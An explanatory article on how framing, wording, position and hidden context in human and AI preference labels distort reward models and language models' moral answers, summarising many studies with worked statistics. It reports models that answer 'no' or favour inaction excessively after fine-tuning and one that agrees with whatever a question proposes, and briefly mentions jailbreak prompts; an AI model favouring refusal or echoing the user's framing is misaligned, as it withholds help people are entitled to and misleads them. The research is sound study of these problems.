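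If the two wordings shift answers by unequal amounts, combining their labels can pick the wrong winner. If the "saved" wording reflects people's real views and only the "die" wording distorts them, Answer A should win easily, but it gets only 47% of the combined labels.

### When every rater sees the same presentation

The table gives the chance that a majority picks Answer A. The numbers of raters are odd to avoid ties.

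| Raters | All see "saved" | All see "die" | Separate coin toss for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 12% | 46% |
| 25 | 99% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 27% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 3% |

If all raters see the same wording, 25 of them are enough to make the majority answer almost certain, but the two wordings produce opposite majorities. When a separate coin toss decides which wording each rater sees, the vote is so close to a tie that even the majority of 101 raters often picks the answer that is less popular overall.

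Now suppose the developer tosses the coin only once and shows the same wording to 100 raters. If a choice of Answer A counts as 1 and a choice of Answer B as 0, then before the toss a choice has an expected value of 0.47 and a variance of 0.47 × 0.53, or 0.249.

Once the wording is fixed, the raters choose independently. But the wording puts the probability of choosing Answer A 0.25 above the overall average for all of them, or 0.25 below it for all of them. Any two raters' choices therefore have a covariance of 0.25², or 0.0625, and the correlation between them is

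*r* = 0.0625 / 0.249 = 0.25

To see how much information the 100 labels contain, let *v* be the variance of one choice and *n* the number of raters. The variance of the total is made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = (*v*/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The average of *m* independent choices would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

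*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.25) = 3.9

So 100 raters who share a wording estimate the overall 47% about as precisely as four independent raters would. Hiring 10,000 raters hardly helps, because *m* can't exceed 1/*r*, which is about 4.

The developer would have trouble noticing this. The 100 labels will come out close to either 72% or 22%. If the developer splits the raters into two groups to check that they agree, the groups will agree well, but all the labels were collected under one wording, so the check can't detect the wording's effect.

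### Why the jury theorem does not apply

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Suppose the gamble really is the better programme. Averaged over the two wordings, a rater picks it 53% of the time, so each rater is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If a separate coin toss decides the wording for each of 1,001 raters, the majority is right 97% of the time, in line with the theorem. If one toss decides the wording for all of them, the majority is right only when it selects "die", which happens half the time. If every prompt says "saved", the majority is almost always wrong.

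The theorem requires the jurors' votes to be independent once we know which answer is better. Raters' labels are independent only once we also know the wording. If the word "saved" misleads one rater, it is more likely to mislead the others who saw it.

### When the presentation goes with the content

A reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw, so it pools labels across prompts as well as across raters. Labels on other prompts could in principle dilute the effect of one prompt's wording, but this depends on how wording correlates with content in the dataset.

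If the dataset contains disease questions in both wordings, the reward model can score the answers differently under each, since the wording is part of the prompt. The scores that best fit the labels put Answer A 0.94 points ahead under "saved" and 1.27 points behind under "die". So a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly has learned their framing effect, and more labels will make it reproduce the effect more exactly.

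Suppose instead that every question about a disease uses "saved" and every question about a flood uses "die", and that raters would treat the two subjects alike if the wording were the same. The labels will favour the certain programme for diseases and the gamble for floods. The reward model can fit these labels equally well by basing its scores on the subject, the wording, or a mix of both. These three ways of scoring would give different results only on prompts missing from the dataset, such as a disease question that uses "die".

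| What the reward model ties the difference to | Score difference for Answer A | Predicted share for Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 0.94 | 72% |
| Subject and wording equally | −0.16 | 46% |
| The wording | −1.27 | 22% |

The raters themselves would choose Answer A 22% of the time. In the first row, the reward model has turned a wording effect into what looks like a value, namely caution about diseases and boldness about floods. More labels of the same kind can't correct this, because they are equally consistent with all three rows.

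The wording of answers can cause the same confusion. If raters prefer answers that mention saving lives, and cautious answers usually do, the reward model may give higher scores for caution, for that wording, or for both. A language model trained on those scores could then become more cautious even though the raters only liked the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on some inconsistent choices. If someone picks Answer A in 75% of contexts, that person has a weak preference for it, and the model can learn that share. They object when the choices vary with something the model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order. In the disease question, the developer chooses how often each wording appears, and so partly sets how often people pick each answer.

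### Influences that the dataset does not record

The reward model's input includes the wording of the prompt, but usually not which answer was on the left, what the rater had judged before, or which question the developer asked the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call an influence *hidden context* if it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

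They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such labels ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score.

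This can produce odd results. Suppose there is also an Answer C, a clumsier version of Answer B. In 55% of comparisons, raters follow an instruction that leads them to rank the answers A, B, C. In the other 45%, a different instruction leads them to rank the answers B, C, A. Nobody records which instruction applied.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
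| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most raters choose Answer A over Answer B when they compare the two directly, but Answer B gets the highest score because it easily beats Answer C, its clumsy copy. In the decoy experiments, a third option changed what individuals chose. Here nobody's choice between A and B depends on C, so the distortion comes entirely from combining the labels.

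Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted ranking normally matches the ranking by average value if the hidden influence adds random noise to each answer's value, and the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Misread lines and lapses of attention may roughly meet these conditions, but an instruction that consistently favours cautious answers does not, because its effect depends on the answer.

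No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking of answers by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority would benefit greatly from the information. The labels record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include the information.

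To test the effect in practice, they used a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without including in the third model's training data which criteria the raters had used. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training.

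| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The question raters were asked clearly affected what the reward models learned. But the two questions are about different things, so raters were right to answer them differently. The two halves also contain different comparisons, so the results combine the effects of question and content. Kern and colleagues' hate speech experiment avoids both problems because it varied only the screen layout, which still affected the trained models' accuracy.

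### How training can enlarge a small shift

The effect of wording on a trained language model can be larger than its effect on the raters. Developers adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, and in the idealised version of this process, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, the final probability of an answer is proportional to

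(its original probability) × exp(*β* × its score)

The number *β* is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by *g*, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one become exp(*βg*).

If *β* is 10, for example, a 55% majority in the labels gives a score difference of 0.20 and odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the language model gives the favoured answer 88% of the time. With the 72% majority under "saved", the figure is over 99.9%. An equal mix of wordings produces a near tie in the labels, with 47% for answer A, but the model gives answer A only 23% of the time, a much stronger lean towards the gamble than the raters showed.

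There is some evidence of this kind of confidence in trained models. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reports that most language models gave varied answers to morally ambiguous questions, but that four large commercial models, all extensively trained on human preferences, consistently recommended one action across different phrasings of the question. The four also had similar preferences. The comparison isn't controlled, and size or other training could also explain the difference. Still, it suggests that preference training can make a model less sensitive to wording, since a shift in wording no longer changes the answer if one option is far enough ahead.

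### Yes–no wording and inaction in language models

The best-known test of moral wording effects in language models is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In its first study, 285 people and several language models responded to 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, which suggests a stronger *omission bias*, the preference for harm through inaction over equal harm through action.

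Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested whether reversing the question changed the verdict. In one version, a user on an important call might ask whether to leave and help a roommate in trouble, and in the other, whether to stay on the call. Someone who answers "no" to both has recommended opposite actions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

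The models' larger gaps don't rule out that they inherited people's sensitivity to wording from the labels. Copying alone should have produced gaps about the same size as people's, but training could have enlarged a small gap. For example, if raters favoured "no" by 52.3% to 47.7%, a difference of 4.6 points, a *β* of 10 would raise the language model's share of "no" answers to about 72%.

Labels could also produce this result even if the raters showed no framing effect. When users ask whether they should do something risky, "no" is often the better answer, and raters may rightly prefer it. A reward model could then learn to favour "no" in general, including when the user asks whether to stay on the call. This would be another case of presentation correlating with content, but nobody seems to have tested whether it happened.

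*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) showed that the yes–no effect combines several biases. When a model answers "no", the answer may reflect a bias toward the word itself, its position, or the verdict it expresses. Huang varied word, position and verdict separately in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, showed the largest overall effect. When "yes" was printed first, the model endorsed the course with better consequences 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of these points to the word and 21 to its position. When "no" was printed first, the two effects partly cancelled, leaving a gap of 49 points.

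GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly free of the effect when Huang used the same test, with a gap of only 8 points. But when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. This tendency measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects when it used as much reasoning as possible.

A single bias in human raters seems unlikely to explain all of these patterns. A bias toward "no" and a bias toward agreement are nearly opposites, and the two models that showed them come from different companies with different training data. Some of the effects are also unlike anything in the human evidence on moral framing. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with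 "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other AI models record which course each answer recommended. Both families of AI judges found a clear recommendation in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers. For each dilemma, the recommendations agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses (median correlation 0.87). The yes–no effects may therefore matter less in ordinary conversation, where users rarely ask for a one-word answer. But Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user wrote "die" instead of "saved".

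### Inaction across 218 scenarios

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias with a larger set of cases. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies injured on the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver intervenes. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

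The eight models answered this way in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary moral questions, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was about 30% for the selected scenarios and 17% for a random sample from the full pool.

Answering "no" twice may reflect a belief that people need a stronger reason to act than to let events run their course, rather than a mistake. A model that rarely answers "no" twice can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often, but it chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model.

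Larger models were less prone to inaction in all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Meta probably used much the same labels for both, in which case the labels alone can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show when in training the bias appeared.

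*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) says it is unsettled whether order and wording effects are larger in language models than in humans.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues tried to find the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Maier concluded that the biases came from the effort to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

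The Centaur result shows that fine-tuning on data from people doesn't always produce these biases. But chatbot tuning usually combines preference labels with example answers and safety training, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects, so the biases could come from any of them.

The pretrained model might also have a hidden susceptibility to wording that fine-tuning makes visible. Huang models the probability of endorsing a course under two opposite presentations as

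*F*((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)

where *θ* is how strongly the model favours the course, *m* is how far the presentation shifts it, and *s* is how much the model hedges. Suppose that a model is undecided, so *θ* is zero, and that *m* is 0.3. If the model hedges a lot, with an *s* of 1, the two presentations produce answers 15 percentage points apart. If it is decisive, with an *s* of 0.1, they are about 90 points apart. The presentation has shifted both models equally, but a small experiment might detect the effect only in the second. Fine-tuning that just made a model more decisive could therefore seem to have created a bias.

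*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated pretraining from fine-tuning more directly, by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo and T5. It measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on three of these biases. Afterwards, some of their scores on those three were large and in opposite directions. For one bias in judging logical arguments, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1.

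When Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on the other's fine-tuning data, the overall pattern of biases followed the pretrained model more than the data. They found the same with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. They interpret this to mean that pretraining creates a tendency and fine-tuning brings it out or modifies it. A simple comparison of models before and after fine-tuning would instead have attributed the biases to the fine-tuning data.

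This weakens the case that labels cause the biases, but doesn't rule it out. Itzhak and colleagues swapped sets of instructions paired with example answers, not preference labels, and their models were small by current standards. Their result also concerns the biases as a whole, so fine-tuning data could still be the main cause of a particular one, such as the tendency to answer "no" to moral questions.

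### Reward models asked for the best and the worst

Reward models are closer to the labels than finished language models are, so they might show more clearly what the labels contributed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 per model) as an answer, and repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

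Many fragments scored badly as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the "worst" scores were not simply the "best" scores in reverse. This doesn't show much about framing, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question and "depends" is a reasonable answer to both.

A second result looks more like a human framing effect. When asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When asked for the worst, five distinguished more sharply between negative words. Christian and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people chose between two holidays. People picking a holiday looked for good features, while those cancelling one looked for bad features, so an option with many of both could be picked and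 cancelled more often than one with few of either.

They suggest that developers may cause the asymmetry by asking raters which answer is better rather than which is worse. If so, reward models may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one, which matters for preventing harm. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models on labels from the opposite question, and the asymmetry reversed with the prompt in only half of the models. The pattern also needn't be an error, because someone looking for the best thing ever has good reason to pay more attention to differences between positive words.

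The same study found signs of influence from pretraining. More common words tended to get higher scores, even though a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. This was partly because positive words are more common. After accounting for that, the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", but only two for "best".

In a follow-up, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. They found that the Gemma models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama models favored words about individual achievement and freedom. The differences were small to medium (*d* between 0.40 and 0.43).

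The pattern held even when the reward models were trained the same way on the same preference data. It was already present in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, before any training on preference labels. Christian and colleagues also varied the source and amount of preference data, and found the difference surprisingly durable.

Labels therefore don't fully determine how a reward model scores responses, and a wording effect in those scores could also come from the model's pretraining text. That text includes many passages in which people describe the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, and react differently depending on the wording. A language model could learn the human framing effect from these passages without training on any preference labels.

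Isolating the contribution of labels would require training two reward models from the same pretrained model on the same pairs of answers. One would be trained on labels from raters who saw "saved" and the other on labels from raters who saw "die", but both would receive the same neutral prompt. If the models fully inherited the effect from the labels, their score differences on the disease question would be about 2.2 points apart. If pretraining alone determined the scores, there would be no gap. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for moral answers.

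## Which ways of collecting and fitting labels reduce the damage?

Developers can reduce the damage most by varying the presentation while they collect labels. Later statistical corrections can remove a position effect, but not the effect of a wording that every rater saw. It is easier to vary the presentation with AI judges than with human raters, but many AI judges have large position effects of their own.

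### Varying what raters see

To counterbalance positions, the developer shows each answer on the left to half of the raters. This takes almost no extra work, and it keeps either answer from gaining from a general preference for the left. Raters who pick the left answer by default still shrink the winner's lead, as when 80% support became 71% in the earlier example. The developer should store the positions with each label, because a later correction needs them.

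The developer can randomise item order by shuffling the prompts separately for each rater. If all raters see the prompts in the same order, the case before the disease question can shift all their verdicts in the same direction. With separate shuffles, different cases precede the question, so the shifts partly cancel. This also takes little extra work, but it doesn't change the overall mix of prompts. If most of the prompts are about violence, most raters will still see a violent case just before the disease question.

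Varying the wording takes more work, because someone has to write a second version of the prompt and check that it describes the same case. For the disease question, making the versions match would include adding "exactly" to the numbers.

### How to spend 100 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 100 labels on the disease question and wants to estimate what share of raters would choose Answer A if half saw each wording. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, the share is 47%. The table gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from 47%.

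| How the developer assigns the wording | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One coin toss for all 100 raters | 0.25 |
| A separate coin toss for each rater | 0.05 |
| Exactly 50 raters for each wording | 0.04 |

The variance of a single label is 0.72 × 0.28 under "saved" and 0.22 × 0.78 under "die", an average of 0.187. With 50 labels under each wording, the variance of the estimate is 0.187/100, or 0.0019, so the standard error is 0.043. If one coin toss decides the wording for everyone, the estimate centres on a figure 0.25 too high or too low. That adds 0.25² to the variance and raises the standard error to √0.0644, or 0.25.

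Most questions can be worded in more than two ways. If the share choosing Answer A varied across many possible wordings with a standard deviation of 0.25, ten random wordings with ten labels each would estimate the average share with a standard error of about 0.09. A developer with many similar prompts can also give each prompt one wording at random. This needs no extra labels and prevents a pattern where disease prompts always use "saved" and flood prompts always use "die".

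Collecting labels under both wordings isn't enough, because a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn a different score for each version. The developer can prevent this by attaching every label to both versions of the prompt, which makes the best-fitting score difference −0.12 under both. But the reward model can then no longer learn from these labels that a frightened user needs a gentler answer.

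### Is 47% the right target?

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, studied how to infer preferences from choices that depend on presentation, using data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. Under plausible assumptions, they can identify the preferences of people who choose the same option under every frame. To recover everyone's preferences, a researcher also has to know how preferences relate to sensitivity to the frame.

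If "saved" never pushes anyone towards the gamble, then 22% of people choose the certain programme under both wordings, 28% choose the gamble under both, and the other 50% follow the wording. Among the consistent people, 44% favour the certain programme. The choices of the other half don't show which programme they favour, so the true share of all people who favour the certain programme could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. The even mix gives 47% because it divides the people who follow the wording equally between the two programmes.

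On the same assumption, the same option always leads in the even mix and among consistent people, but its margin can differ a lot. If 90% chose Answer A under one wording and 30% under the other, A's share in the even mix would be 60%. Since 30% of people would choose A under both wordings and 10% would choose B under both, A's share among consistent people would be 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. The score differences would be 0.41 for the even mix and 1.10 for consistent people.

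If people whose answers change with the wording have no prior preference, neither figure describes what they want. The even mix is still a sensible default for the disease question, because it gives both wordings equal weight and correctly shows a near tie. But a developer who wants to predict raters' reactions to real prompts should use each wording as often as users do. Developers can also show raters both wordings and let them reconsider, though this takes more time per label.

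### Repeated items

A developer can repeat some comparisons unchanged, as in the within-subjects experiments, to separate the effect of a new wording or position from labelers' ordinary inconsistency.

Repeats are much better for measuring the reversal rate on a task than for grading individual raters, because a few repeats give little information about one person. If a rater reverses 20% of the time, the rate measured from 20 repeats has a standard error of nine percentage points. The standard error of the average across 50 such raters is only 1.3 points. Each repeat also uses a label that could have gone to a new comparison.

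### Ties and "cannot decide"

Raters who must choose between answers they find equal may choose by position. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For closely matched pairs of models, the median share of ties was 21.1%, and ties became less common as the gap between the models grew.

One way to include ties is the Rao–Kupper model, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts for training language models. In this model,

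P(A chosen over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + *ν* exp(*b*))

and a larger *ν* makes ties more common. If *ν* is 2 and the scores are equal, each answer wins a third of the time and the rest are ties. If Answer A leads by 1, it wins 57.6% of the time, Answer B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties.

Without a tie option, raters might split those ties at random. Answer A would get 71%, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give a lead of 0.90 instead of 1. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) warns of this kind of distortion. If the developer allowed ties but discarded them, the lead would be 1.31. Under a different model, published by Davidson in 1970, discarding ties would not distort the lead, because the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the scores.

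A tie can also mean several things. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) found in a small study that indecision can't be treated as a coin toss between the options. A rater may find two answers about euthanasia equally good, find both unacceptable, or feel unqualified to judge. Separate buttons for these would be more informative, but they would complicate the screen and leave fewer decided comparisons. They would also do little to reduce wording effects, since a rater swayed by the word "saved" may not feel undecided.

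### Adding a term for position

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the effect of order within a pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) compares this effect to home advantage in sport. If *F* is the Bradley–Terry formula and *h* is the advantage of being first, the probability of choosing Answer A is

*F*(*a* − *b* + *h*) when A is first
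*F*(*a* − *b* − *h*) when A is second

Suppose Answer A leads by 1 and *h* is 2, a very strong position effect. Raters would choose Answer A 95% of the time when it came first and 27% when it came second. The average is 61%, which the ordinary formula converts into a lead of only 0.45. With the order term, the developer recovers both the lead of 1 and the position effect of 2. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that scores fitted to such averages are generally wrong, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the gap between the answers.

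The developer can estimate *h* from pairs that raters see in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove that some loops of comparisons also work. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named answer always on the left. The true score differences around the loop add up to zero, so the three measured differences add up to 3*h*. But if a new model's answers are always on the left and an old model's always on the right, the developer can't use the data to distinguish a preference for the new model from a preference for the left.

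The order term works because swapping the answers turns an advantage of *h* into an equal disadvantage. Changing the wording has no such symmetry, since "saved" and "die" may move people by different amounts. That is why the disease question left two equations with three unknowns.

An order term also cannot separate the appeal of what an answer recommends from the appeal of its wording. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI judges. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders identifies the position effect, but corrections for biases tied to particular answers depend on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

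The standard order term also has the same value for every pair. That may be wrong if, for example, position matters more when both answers are long.

### Training methods for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed a correction for labels that flip at random. Training normally minimises a *loss*, which is larger when the model predicts a recorded choice badly. If a share *e* of the labels have flipped, they replace it with

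[(1 − *e*) × loss for the recorded choice − *e* × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2*e*)

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have calculated from the correct labels. The same idea applied to percentages gives

corrected share = (recorded share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

In the earlier example, flipping 15% of the labels turned 80% into 71%. The correction recovers the original figure, since (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80. It also requires more labels, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is about twice as many at a 15% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

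Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews after randomly reversing 40% of 10,000 preference labels. On a scale where higher means more positive, the model scored 0.99 with the correction and 0.88 with ordinary direct preference optimization. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99. The test favours the method, which was designed for this kind of label reversal.

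Real raters flip some comparisons more often than others. On the easy kidney pairs, for example, nearly everyone chose the same patient every time. With *e* at 15%, the correction would raise a 99% share to an impossible 120%.

For a systematic shift, the correction moves the result in the wrong direction. Under the "saved" wording, 72% choose Answer A, and the developer would like to get closer to 47%. With *e* at 15%, the correction raises the share to 81%. Random flips pull a result towards an even split, so undoing them pushes it further away. Getting from 72% to 47% would require assuming that 47% of the labels meant for the gamble had flipped and that none of the others had. Only labels collected under another wording could justify that assumption.

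### Graded answers

Some developers ask raters how much better one answer is than the other, then often adjust the training by hand, such as by requiring a score gap of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these numbers don't come from any model of how people give such ratings.

Their alternative places score differences on a line and learns where to divide it into segments. A difference in the middle segment means "about equal or unsure", one in the segments on either side means a slight preference, and so on. The trained models predicted ratings within one level about 85% of the time.

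This helps with close comparisons, because a slight preference no longer counts as much as a strong one. If the position effect is the same for every pair, off-centre dividing lines between rating levels could also absorb it. But if the word "saved" makes everyone favour the certain programme slightly more, all the ratings shift and the reward model learns a larger lead for that programme. The middle level also mixes raters who find the answers equal with raters who don't know.

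### Removing or down-weighting raters

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes a strict filter. The experimenters asked 60 people how likely they were to prefer one image to another, then asked about the same pair in reverse. The two probabilities should add up to about 1. The experimenters removed anyone whose total exceeded 1.1 on any of four pairs. This left 29 people, whose average preferences were stronger. A rule like this catches people who misunderstand the task, but stronger preferences aren't necessarily more accurate.

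Filters can also remove sincere people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared methods for finding raters who answer without doing the work. Most such raters gave answers that looked like those of good raters. Some methods were much more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed. With most methods, removing more raters narrowed the range of opinions without catching spam more accurately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that giving less weight to people who often disagree with the majority could further marginalise minority views.

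Removing inconsistent raters can change the result even if every remaining label is sincere. Suppose 60 raters favour Answer A and 40 favour Answer B. Half of A's supporters weigh several considerations and sometimes waver, so the developer removes them. B now wins by 40 to 30. This could easily happen with moral questions, since the people whose judgments about the kidney patients were least stable also seemed to weigh the most features. Filtering by stability would have given more influence to people who looked mainly at one feature.

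The choice of threshold also affects how many ratings count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues counted 54% of rating pairs in PRISM as inconsistent with a fixed gap of 15 points, but 21% when the gap had to be at least twice the standard deviation of the rater's own differences. Their figure of 18.6% for verdicts that flipped after filtering may also depend on the threshold.

A filter also doesn't reduce the wording effect if all raters saw "saved", because a rater who always responds to that word looks consistent. It is safer to remove only raters who fail easy checks, for example by contradicting themselves about an obviously bad answer, and to compare the results with and without them.

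### Position effects in AI judges

An AI judge can compare the same answers in both orders without remembering the first attempt, so its position effect is easy to measure. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three small models gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases when the order of the answers was reversed.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between summaries of science news that were nearly equal in length. The table shows how often each model picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different summary when the order was swapped.

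| Judge | Article above summaries: first / second | Article below summaries: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the AI judge favoured the summary printed next to the article. The net advantage of a position, calculated by subtracting one figure in each cell from the other, ranged from 1 to 51 percentage points. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, human raters favoured the second answer by about 5 points. Most of the AI judges showed a larger position bias than that, though the tasks were different.

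Judges also differ greatly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall position effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on order for 908 pairs. For 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and for only one did it choose whichever came first both times.

### Moral questions and wording

*Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models which of two violations was morally worse, such as hurting someone physically or betraying a group. It tried to rank seven moral principles from each model's choices at each of six levels of severity. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 cases. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. The models chose with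 their first word, before any reasoning, so a judge that reasons first might do better.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One AI model rewrote the posts while keeping the conflict the same, and four others, released in 2024 and 2025, judged who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as resubmitting the same post would. Changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", altered 24.3%.

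The instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed whether the verdict came before the explanation, or where the instructions appeared, verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Their sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it may have included more hard cases than usual. Even so, developers who use AI judges for moral labels should vary the instructions as well as the wording of the prompt.

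### Does judging both orders help?

Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts change with the order, and adding an order term to the model can correct for the effect. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in both orders. When they used data in which nearly all pairs appeared in only one order, ordinary pooled scores became much worse at predicting human choices, but scores fitted with an order term for each judge stayed accurate.

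Averaging both orders can make a model's unstable priorities look stable. In the study of moral values, averaging across orders and severity levels gave four of the five models a clear ranking with physical harm as the worst violation. For at least three of those four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of choices.

A tie option doesn't reliably help either. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the choices, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article above the summaries, it rose from 53% to 70%, although the judge chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs. For judges that scored separate criteria, adding both a tie option and a written analysis before scoring reduced disagreement by 44–65%. But the judges then called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders, and picked a consistent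 winner in only 9–29%.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Huang found that maximum reasoning nearly removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect on moral dilemmas, but the model still leaned towards one answer word. In GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning reduced the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposed, from 0.42 to 0.22. Swapping only "approve" and "oppose" would not have revealed this improvement, because the result of that test barely changed.

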